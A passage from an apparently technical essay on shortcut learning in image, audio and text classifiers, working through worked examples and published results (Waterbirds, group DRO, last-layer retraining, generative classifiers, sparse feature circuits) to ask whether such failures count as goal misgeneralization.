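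The drawback is that almost anything then has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize its behavioral objective, and note that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and the reward $R_f$ above works the same way. In the dispute over adversarial examples, Nakkiran similarly objects that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features is vacuous because every data distribution has such features.

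Shah and colleagues require the task to be non-trivial, which excludes the bottle cap but doesn't settle which other tasks are trivial. A reasonable rule is that a goal must be much simpler than a list of the system's outputs and must predict what the system will do with new inputs. "Report the background" meets both conditions, since it is short and predicts the answers to pictures that nobody has tried yet. Those predictions can also be wrong, as they partly were for the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes, so the claim that a classifier behaves as if this were its task is substantive.

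But calling the classifier's task a goal adds little, because saying that it uses the background as its rule leads to the same predictions about every picture. Knowing the maze agent's goal, by contrast, lets an observer predict routes the agent has never taken, including how it will get around a new obstacle. This difference is a good reason to prefer "shortcut" for the bird classifier, and it holds even if no one finds a search process inside the maze agent.

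## Whether the training objective itself favours the shortcut

The bird classifier learned from correct labels to rely too much on the background, whether or not that counts as a goal. The background rule may have had the lowest loss, training may have missed a rule based on the bird itself that had a lower loss, or the two rules may have had the same loss. A small calculation shows that correct labels are compatible with all three explanations.

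### A worked example

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Some birds are distant or half hidden, so the visible body indicates the right class only with probability c. Within each class, the background and the visible body are independent cues. Every label is correct, because the annotators know the species even when the picture doesn't show it clearly.

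The choice between the cues matters only when they disagree. Say that the background points to "waterbird" and the body to "landbird". This happens with probability 0.95(1 − c) if the bird is a waterbird and 0.05c if it is a landbird, so the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{conflict})}{P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{conflict})} = \frac{0.95\,(1-c)}{0.05\,c}.$$

At c = 0.90, when the background and the body indicate different labels, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right, so the best classifier follows the background. It is right on 95% of pictures like those in training, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses only the body. When the backgrounds are random, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%.

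At c = 0.99, when the body and the background disagree, the odds are 99 to 19 in favour of the body. A network that follows the background is right 95% of the time, while one that follows the body is right 99% of the time, so the first does worse on the training objective. The two cues are equally reliable at c = 0.95, and below that the objective favours the background.

If both cues are always right in training, the task is underspecified, and inductive bias determines which rule the network learns.

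| Body cue right in training | Background right in training | Best rule in a conflict | If the network follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | Follow the background | The data are at fault |
| 99% | 95% | Follow the body | Learning is at fault |
| 100% | 100% | Training has no conflicts | The task is underspecified |

When the training data make the objective favour the shortcut, the failure is what D'Amour and colleagues call structural. It is a poor example of misgeneralization, because the network learned what the objective rewarded. The designers need to use different pictures or weight the existing ones differently. When the pictures already support the right rule but the network fails to learn it, a better training method could fix the problem. In the underspecified case, the designers can add images for which the shortcut and the right rule give different answers,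 or change the inductive bias.

Cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the background can lower the loss even when the body is the more reliable cue. At c = 0.99, the lowest possible average loss is 0.199 using the background alone, 0.056 using the body alone and 0.030 using both. When the cues conflict, the best predictor follows the body, but the background lowers the probability it gives that answer to 84%. The background stops being useful only when the body cue is always right.

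A second complication is that training lowers the loss on a finite set of pictures, where memorizing the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, works as well as recognizing the birds. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes therefore classified even the exceptions in its training set correctly. The network they stopped early classified only 7.1% of the waterbirds on land in its training set correctly.

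### How reliable the bird is as a cue

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues count Waterbirds and CelebA as tasks where the core feature determines the label. In the worked example, this means c = 1, so the best predictor for the training pictures is also the best for pictures with any other mix of backgrounds.

That fairly describes the task for an expert birdwatcher, but c also depends on who or what is classifying the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual mix, and it was right 93.7% of the time in its worst group when tested on plain gray backgrounds. At c = 0.937, the odds would slightly favor the background when the two cues conflict. The comparison is rough, because the figure comes from the worst group and a network uses graded evidence rather than two yes-or-no cues.

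Other evidence also indicates that the background helps an imperfect network. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to do well on every combination of bird and background, its average accuracy on new pictures fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, with each combination weighted by its share of the training data. Some of that loss may have other causes, but it suggests that a network this good at recognizing birds gains a few percentage points by using the background. The objective may therefore slightly favor the shortcut for the network, though it wouldn't for an expert.

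The pneumonia networks are probably closer to c = 0.90. In Zech and colleagues' data, ranking the combined images by hospital alone was more accurate than the network's ranking of patients within either hospital, so a learner that fitted those labels as well as possible would have used the hospital.

### Why training can miss the better rule

Simplicity bias, an older explanation for shortcuts, applies to the underspecified case. It is the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones, so if a color and a shape both predict the label perfectly, the network learns the color. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and it would typically learn to follow the arrows.

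Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. One proposed reason is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The process follows from the shape of the loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy on one picture is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, meaning how strongly the network's score favors the right label. The strength with which that picture changes the network is proportional to

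$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Under the logistic loss, each picture's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the network favours the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. Once the network can classify most pictures by a large margin from the background, those pictures hardly change it any more, even though they also show birds it could learn from.

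Pezeshki and colleagues proved that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's response to another. Their proof covers two features, two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on blond men from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

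Their test on colored digits is weaker evidence about training with correct labels, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. A model that read every digit correctly would have matched the labels 75% of the time, while color matched them 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training set. A model trained in the ordinary way followed the color and scored 23.7% when the correlation was reversed, but the training objective had rewarded it for following the color.

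Starvation doesn't fully explain Waterbirds either. The 56 waterbirds on land keep a small margin as long as the network relies on the background, so the loss on them should keep pushing the network to learn about birds. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why this pressure can fail, using only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature always predicts the label, a simple linear rule is enough to use it, and the shortcut takes only two values and sometimes predicts the wrong label.

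At first they could not reproduce the failure. If the body is a single number, +1 or −1, and the background is another, the training set has only four distinct points. A fully optimized linear classifier ignores the background on these points, however strong the correlation is. They found two features of real data that change this result.

One reason training favours the shortcut is that real birds vary in appearance. Among the linear classifiers that fit the training data, gradient descent eventually finds the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on real images, the weights needed to do this without a shortcut grow with the number of examples. Classifying every picture by the bird's body therefore takes larger weights than using the background for most pictures and the body for the few exceptions, so training ends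 up using the background.

The shortcut's weight has a proven lower bound. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions, where the background doesn't match the label, divided by the size needed to classify every picture. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r. When r = 1/25, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background to the opposite value then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any picture that had a margin of 1.

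The other feature is that pictures whose background matches the label far outnumber those whose background doesn't. At the start of training, every picture changes the parameters by about the same amount, so with a 95% match the background's weight grows nine-tenths as fast as it would with a perfect match. Later pictures can correct this, but only very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the output falls roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so its share at a thousand steps would not halve until about a million steps.

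To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a data set in which the shortcut did not help predict the label, then copied the pictures in which the shortcut gave the correct label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the copies added no new information, networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, both with handwritten digits and with small photographs.

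Puli and colleagues produced shortcut learning in a linear classifier with fewer parameters than training examples. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. One was the label itself, another (the shortcut) matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, with a loss of around a billionth, so the failure wasn't caused by incomplete training. On new examples where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to memorize the exceptions.

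The classifier relied on the shortcut because the shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature, so it needed only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore attribute the result to gradient descent's tendency to maximize the smallest margin. They also show that an assumption in the gradient starvation proof doesn't hold in their task, although spectral decoupling works there. The two accounts give different mechanisms, but in both, training with cross-entropy and gradient descent leads to the shortcut even when the core feature alone is enough to fit every label.

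These proofs are mainly about linear classifiers, though both groups found similar failures in networks. The proofs may describe the last layer of the bird classifier fairly well, since that layer is a linear classifier on the features below it, and Kirichenko and colleagues repaired most of the failure by replacing only that layer.

### A proof for a network that cannot memorize

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) explains shortcut learning without relying on memorization. It studies a two-layer network that gets fresh examples at every training step, so there is no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. Each example is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is a shortcut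 that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

All the labels are correct and determined by the first two values, so the expected loss favors the XOR rule whenever the shortcut has any exceptions. But as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens after roughly as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

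The proof follows the network's weights through training. The weights on the shortcut and on the XOR feature both grow in proportion to their size, but the shortcut's weights also get a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, so they quickly become larger. Most examples then have large margins and contribute very little to further learning, so the XOR feature almost stops growing. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this kind of suppression, and the proof shows it in a network that doesn't behave like a linear function.

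The theorem holds only if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, which is a demanding condition. As the problem grows, the exceptions therefore become vanishingly rare and the extra loss from ignoring the XOR rule approaches zero, so the proven case approaches the underspecified one. The theorem also covers a limited amount of training and doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR.

In simulations with 100 values and a large enough fixed share of exceptions, the network did eventually learn XOR. Some of its units specialized in the XOR feature while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyzed an idealized version with one unit, where the XOR feature starts small and grows at the rate

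$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This gives 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. Exceptions at the rate found in Waterbirds would therefore delay learning in this simple model but not prevent it. The result fits the evidence that a network can contain good information about birds while its answers still depend partly on the background. It is a less direct guide to the bird classifier, which could draw on features from ImageNet instead of learning from scratch.

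### The same labels with a different objective

If the objective and training method are partly responsible, changing them should help even when the pictures and labels stay the same. Puli and colleagues tried this by altering cross-entropy so that it stops rewarding margins beyond a certain size. This discourages use of the background, because a classifier that uses the background gets larger margins on ordinary pictures than on exceptions, while one that uses only a perfect core feature can give every picture the same margin.

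On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.8%, and four versions of the altered loss gave between 75.9% and 80.5%. Puli and colleagues chose the training settings for these runs using a validation set with labelled backgrounds. When they used only the bird labels, ordinary training scored 69.1% and the altered losses scored between 74.5% and 78.7%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but all four versions scored higher than ordinary training in both cases.

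Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, made a larger change. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which describes what pictures with a given label look like. To classify a picture, it asks how well the picture fits each label and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

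An ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on most pictures by detecting water, but a generative classifier has to account for the whole picture, including the bird. For images, the team used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The predicted label is the one under which the model removes the noise most accurately. The team trained all the models in the comparison below from scratch. "Harder test" means the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a new hospital for Camelyon, and the worst region in a later period for FMoW.

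| Data set | Ordinary, same conditions as training | Generative, same conditions as training | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

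The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the network didn't have to rely on the background to fit the labels. If the background were the better guide when it conflicts with the bird, a perfect generative classifier would follow it too, because Bayes' rule can't change which answer the data favor. The generative classifier did better in both columns, so the ordinary one had missed a rule that the training data supported. The CivilComments result is more ambiguous, because accuracy under training conditions fell by more than ten points. The shortcut may have contained useful information there, or the generative model may have been a weaker classifier.

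The models in the image comparison differed in size and architecture as well as objective. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary network. Li and colleagues found that making the ordinary networks larger didn't help on Waterbirds, but this didn't rule out an effect of architecture. They ran a more controlled test on CivilComments, with the same architecture and number of parameters for both objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for p(y | x) and 61.4% for p(x | y). Training one model to predict both the text and its label gave 35.4%, so learning about the text was not enough without also classifying by how well the text fitted each label.

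The measurements on CivilComments also support the starvation account. The gradient from comments that fitted the shortcut soon fell almost to zero in the ordinary model, but in the generative model it stayed about as large as the gradient from comments that didn't fit it.

Generative classifiers don't always do better. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with a reliable core feature, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than ordinary logistic regression, both in training conditions and after the shift. Diffusion classifiers are also too slow for most practical uses because they must run many times for each picture and label.

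### A perfect shortcut that one classifier did not learn

A network won't necessarily use a correlation in its training data. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognize five kinds of sound and planted one shortcut at a time. For example, every training clip of applause also contained laughter, and no clip of the other four sounds did, so laughter alone was enough to identify applause during training.

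Each classifier was tested on clips of the target sound with and without the extra sound. Recall, averaged between the target and the other classes, fell significantly without the extra sound in four of the five cases. The classifier trained on dog sounds accompanied by clock sounds did about equally well either way (p = 0.433).

The clips with and without the extra sound were different recordings, so one set might be easier to classify. The last column of the table therefore shows the gain from the extra sound minus the gain on the same clips for classifiers trained without a planted shortcut.

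| Target and planted sound | Trained with shortcut: recall with / without it | Trained without shortcut: recall with / without it | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | 0.268 |
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | 0.173 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | 0.124 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | 0.093 |
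| Dog and clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | 0.029 |

The correction roughly halves the effect for birds and more than doubles it for applause, but dogs and clocks still rank last. About 50 test clips per class are too few to rule out a small effect of the clock.

In all five training sets, a rule based on the planted sound fitted as well as one based on the target, so the differences between the classifiers must come from how easily they could learn each sound. All of them used the same fixed audio encoder, with only a small network trained on top, and that encoder may have made speech much easier to detect than a ticking clock. Bolaños and colleagues did not test this. The dog classifier shows that a perfect correlation with true labels doesn't always lead to the shortcut, so any explanation of the cases where it does must include inductive bias.

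### What reweighting repairs

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the best-known repair for Waterbirds, treats the four combinations of bird and background as groups and lowers the loss of whichever is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's updates by it. Simple reweighting instead fixes the weights in advance so that each group counts equally.

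Sagawa and colleagues compared these methods over a range of training settings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with the ordinary average, 88.0% with equal group weights and 91.4% with group DRO. In a language task, equal weights did slightly worse than the ordinary average (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

Reweighting matters much less if the network can memorize its training set. Once every training picture has a loss near zero, the worst group's training loss is near zero too, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. With standard settings and long training, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, though it raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters to prevent memorization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 21.3% to 84.6%.

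Puli and colleagues point out a related limit. If a linear classifier can fit every training example, changing how much each example counts doesn't change the solution that training eventually reaches. That solution is the smallest set of parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1, which doesn't depend on how the examples are weighted. Discarding pictures from the larger groups can lead to a different solution, but it leaves less data to learn from.

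Whether reweighting repairs the specification depends on which row of the worked example applies. Giving all four groups equal weight makes the background right only half the time, so it no longer provides information about the label. At c = 0.90, the odds when the two cues conflict change from 19:9 in favour of the background to 9:1 in favour of the body. Reweighting repairs the specification in this case, because the objective now rewards the right rule instead of the wrong one. It also lowers accuracy on the original mix by five points, which the designers have to be willing to accept.

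At c = 0.99, classifying by the bird's body was already the best rule before reweighting. The new weights only make that rule easier for training to find, so here reweighting compensates for the learner's inductive bias. When both cues predict the label perfectly, as in the version of Waterbirds without conflict images, reweighting cannot help.

Group DRO changes the training objective, but it also uses information that the bird labels don't contain, because someone has to mark the background of every training picture. Critics of the original specification can reasonably call these background labels the missing instruction. The method's success on Waterbirds therefore doesn't show where the fault was.

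The altered losses and the generative classifiers are more informative on this point. Neither adds any information about birds or backgrounds, although both change the formula that training minimizes, so someone who counts the loss as part of the specification could call them repairs too. Both improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without anyone labelling the backgrounds, so at least part of the failure there must come from how networks learn rather than from an instruction the designers left out. Group DRO reached 91.4% while these methods stayed near 80%, which suggests that labelling the backgrounds also helps, but differences in pretraining and settings make it uncertain how much.

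## Whether a shortcut classifier behaves as if detecting the background were its goal

Shah and colleagues attribute goals from behavior alone, so researchers can check the claim about classifiers by counting answers. A bird classifier with the goal of detecting the background should label nearly every conflict image by its background. It must also be able to recognize the bird, because otherwise its failure is just incompetence.

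### Counting answers on conflict images

With two classes, every answer to a conflict image agrees with either the bird or the background, so the error rate on these images is the rate at which the network classifies by background. A pure background detector would have an accuracy near zero on them.

The usual worst-group accuracy covers only one kind of conflict image, normally waterbirds on land. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reported all four combinations for an ordinary network, averaged over five runs. Converted from accuracies, their figures give the share of pictures that the network labeled "waterbird":

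| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| Landbird | 13.5% | 0.4% |

A background detector would score 100% in the water column and 0% in the land column. For this network, moving a waterbird from water to land lowers the share classified as waterbirds by only 24 points, and moving a landbird lowers it by 13. Changing the kind of bird changes the share by 83 points on water and 72 on land. If all four combinations count equally, the network's answers match the background 59% of the time and the bird 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The simple goal that best fits this network is therefore identifying the kind of bird, as its designers intended.

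A weighted mixture of cues fits better than either goal. In symbols, the sum of scores that Kirichenko and colleagues found is

$$s(x) \approx s_{\text{bird}}(x) + s_{\text{background}}(x),$$

where a positive total means "waterbird". On a conflict image the two terms have opposite signs, and the larger one decides the answer. An accuracy of 73% on waterbirds on land then means that the bird's score was the larger one in 73% of those pictures. The network needn't switch between two goals to produce this figure. It can apply the same sum every time and go by the background when the evidence from the bird is weak.

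Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task by training a network to tell water from land, with the bird as the shortcut. This network relied too much on the bird. When bird and background matched in 95% of the training pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.2% after training on balanced pictures.

If birds and backgrounds match perfectly in training, the bird task and the background task have the same training pictures and labels, and only the scoring differs. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when scored on birds and 36.1% when scored on backgrounds. A pure background detector would have scored about 0% on birds and 100% on backgrounds. The two figures probably come from separate runs, so they may not describe exactly the same network, but neither goal describes what training produced.

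### Networks closer to the pure prediction

The network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data comes much closer to behaving as if detecting the background were its goal. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, was 93.8%. If waterbirds on land were again the worst group, these figures imply that the network recognized at least 77% of waterbirds on water, so the land background must have changed its classification of most waterbirds.

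Even so, the published figures don't show how the classifier labeled landbirds on water. If it usually labeled them correctly, its rule was to answer "waterbird" only when both the bird and the background indicated a waterbird, which is different from detecting water. Only images of landbirds on water can distinguish the two rules.

Kirichenko and colleagues got even lower accuracy with colored digits. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) and gave each class its own color in most training pictures. When the color matched the class in 99.5% of those pictures, worst-group accuracy was 0.0%. A color detector would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that the network relied on color everywhere. The figure covers only the worst of the 25 combinations of class and color, and with five classes, a wrong answer isn't necessarily the one the color suggests.

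Texture is a shortcut that no one deliberately added to the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet network on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The network classified only 21.4% of them by shape, whereas people usually classify such pictures by shape.

Backgrounds in ordinary photographs have a weaker effect. On Background Challenge pictures with randomly chosen backgrounds, an ImageNet network gave the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time. "Detect the background" would be a poor description of that network, although the background affects its answers.

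### What a little tuning recovers

Retraining only the last layer tests whether the network could have done the intended task. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to about 500 balanced pictures, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero, and averaged the results of ten fits. The layer can only weight and add up the 2,048 numbers it receives from the rest of the network for each picture, so the information about the bird must already have been in those numbers.

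Shah and colleagues test for capability by comparing quick tuning with learning from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues made almost exactly this comparison. On the same balanced pictures, retraining the last layer gave 93.1%, while training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%, so the bird classifier clearly passes the test.

ImageNet training accounts for most of this result, though. A network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.7% when the team fitted a new last layer to its features. Fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on the balanced pictures gave 89.3%. The results were very different without ImageNet training, as the table shows.

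| Network | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual training | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, stronger penalty on large parameters | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds, no conflict images in the first training | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds, no ImageNet training | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, no ImageNet training | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Colored digits, 95% match | 40.8% | 91.6% |
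| Colored digits, 99.5% match | 0.0% | 80.4% |

The Waterbirds network without ImageNet training had nearly the same accuracy as a background detector would, but it reached only 53.9% after retraining, barely better than guessing. It had apparently not learned to recognize the birds from fewer than 5,000 training pictures, so its failure looks like a failure of capability. On CelebA, which is far larger, the network learned useful features of hair color without ImageNet training.

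The colored digits with a 99.5% match are the best candidate for goal misgeneralization in this table. The class labels are correct, and in one training picture in 200 the color doesn't match the label. The network still got every picture in its worst group wrong, and a new last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, this is a toy problem, very different from the bird classifier that people usually cite.

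### Where retraining the last layer falls short

Last-layer retraining changed the texture results much less. After the team retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the ImageNet network classified 34.0% of the test pictures by shape, up from 21.4%. A network trained entirely on such pictures classified 81.4% by shape. The ImageNet network's information about shape was either incomplete or hard to extract with a weighted sum.

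Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar limit in text classifiers. In *UNMASK*, they retrained the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. On CivilComments, the collection of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. They attribute this to syntactic patterns spread across the three classes, which a new last layer can't reweight. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because Shah and colleagues also allow tuning of the whole model.

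Even when retraining works, it may leave part of the shortcut in place. Le and colleagues studied a skin-lesion classifier trained on pictures in which colored patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Some units in the network responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone, but switched to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some of these mixed units, because it can change a unit's weight but not what the unit detects. (Le and colleagues identified the units from activation maps, and they warn that such maps may be inaccurate.)

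*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) explains how the mixing can arise in image networks. The earlier layers keep the object and the background separate by location, but the network then averages over the whole image, which merges them into the same features. Retraining the last layer on these merged features can't eliminate reliance on the shortcut.

It is also unclear why last-layer retraining works so well. Under "neural collapse", the features of all training pictures in a class converge on one point, which would leave little for a new last layer to separate. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measures this convergence and reports that it may not occur in standard training.

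### Features that are present and features that are used

Successful retraining shows that information is present in a network, but not that the original network used it or learned it from the task. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on their joined images, which have a simple digit on top and a harder picture below. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to the full images. The network then classified the bottom half correctly 92.5% of the time for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles.

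A network trained on the full images, with a perfect shortcut, did clearly better than general-purpose features from the top halves only for the digits (99%). For clothes and vehicles, the general-purpose features were about as good, so the network's high readout accuracy there is weak evidence that it had learned the core feature while relying on the shortcut.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and checking whether the network's prediction changes. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with photographs from the Background Challenge, keeping the object in each picture and replacing the background with seven others, including paintings and plain colors. The prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time. This rose to 92.4% after they retrained the network's last layer on pictures with mixed backgrounds.

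Le and colleagues also edited images, pasting patches onto about half of the malignant test images of skin lesions. In their training data, every image with a patch was benign, so a classifier that only detected patches would have called nearly all of the edited images benign. Their classifier recognized 65.0% of the edited images as malignant, compared with 64.4% of the malignant images without patches, so the pasted patches seem to have made no difference.

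A weakness of this test is that edits that leave traces can create a new shortcut. The retrained classifier's accuracy on malignant lesions was 98.6% with a patch and 85.8% without one, though a patch should not make a malignant lesion easier to recognize. The pictures for retraining also had pasted patches on malignant lesions and real ones on benign lesions, so the new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

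Ravuru and Srivastava more systematically distinguish the cues that correlate with a label from the cues a classifier uses. A language model reads training texts without seeing their labels and proposes surface cues, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each cue as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers then keep the cues that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

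They then look at texts that contain the cue but whose true label is not the one associated with it, the textual equivalent of conflict images. If the classifier gives these texts the associated label unusually often, they run a causal test. A language model rewrites each text to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, the program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a set threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

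On MNLI, ten cues passed the statistical filter. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. One cue had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when the cue was present, but neither model used it. Inferring the models' behavior from the correlation alone would have given the wrong answer for that cue and missed the difference between the models.

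A check of 100 accepted edits found that only 94 kept the correct label. The rewriting also often removes several cues at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one cue. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute a single shortcut goal to BERT, because a classifier that uses nine different cues is better described by listing the cues and their strengths.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

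In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the clearest attempt to change what a shortcut classifier uses. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels, though correct, didn't show whether the task was to detect profession or gender.

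They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. Let a be its accuracy on profession where gender and profession are paired as in training, and c its accuracy where they conflict. Then

$$\frac{a+c}{2}=0.619, \qquad \frac{a+(1-c)}{2}=0.874,$$

which gives a ≈ 0.993 and c ≈ 0.245. The classifier went by gender on about 75.5% of the conflicting biographies. Here, unlike in Le and colleagues' bird results, the shortcut describes the answers better than the intended task does.

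Marks and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and found 67 features that mattered. After reading the texts that activated each one most strongly, they judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero.

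| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

By the same arithmetic, removing the features cut the share of conflicting biographies that the classifier labeled by gender from 75.5% to 15.5%. This is stronger evidence of capability than last-layer retraining provides, because the team had not yet retrained anything or added any labeled examples. The original classifier was already using information about profession, but the gender features outweighed it.

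The people who read the features supplied the missing instruction to detect profession, which the training labels could not convey. The method also depends on features that people can understand. When the team tried the method with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which 55 neurons to disable, the classifier reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession.

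Pythia-70M is very small by 2026 standards. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the profession and gender test on three language models and uses the method of Marks and colleagues as a baseline.

### Which definitions of a goal these results satisfy

The usual bird classifier meets the capability requirement in Shah and colleagues' definition, but not the requirement of a near-optimal score on some unintended task. The profession classifier comes closer, with 87.4% on gender, and the colored-digit network may meet the second requirement. Shah and colleagues set no threshold for "near-optimal", so whether the profession classifier qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the term.

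They don't apply it very strictly themselves. In their shield example, they place the agent's goal during the test in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around. If that agent counts, it is hard to exclude the bird classifier just for weighing two cues. A consistent reading would either count both as partial cases or exclude both.

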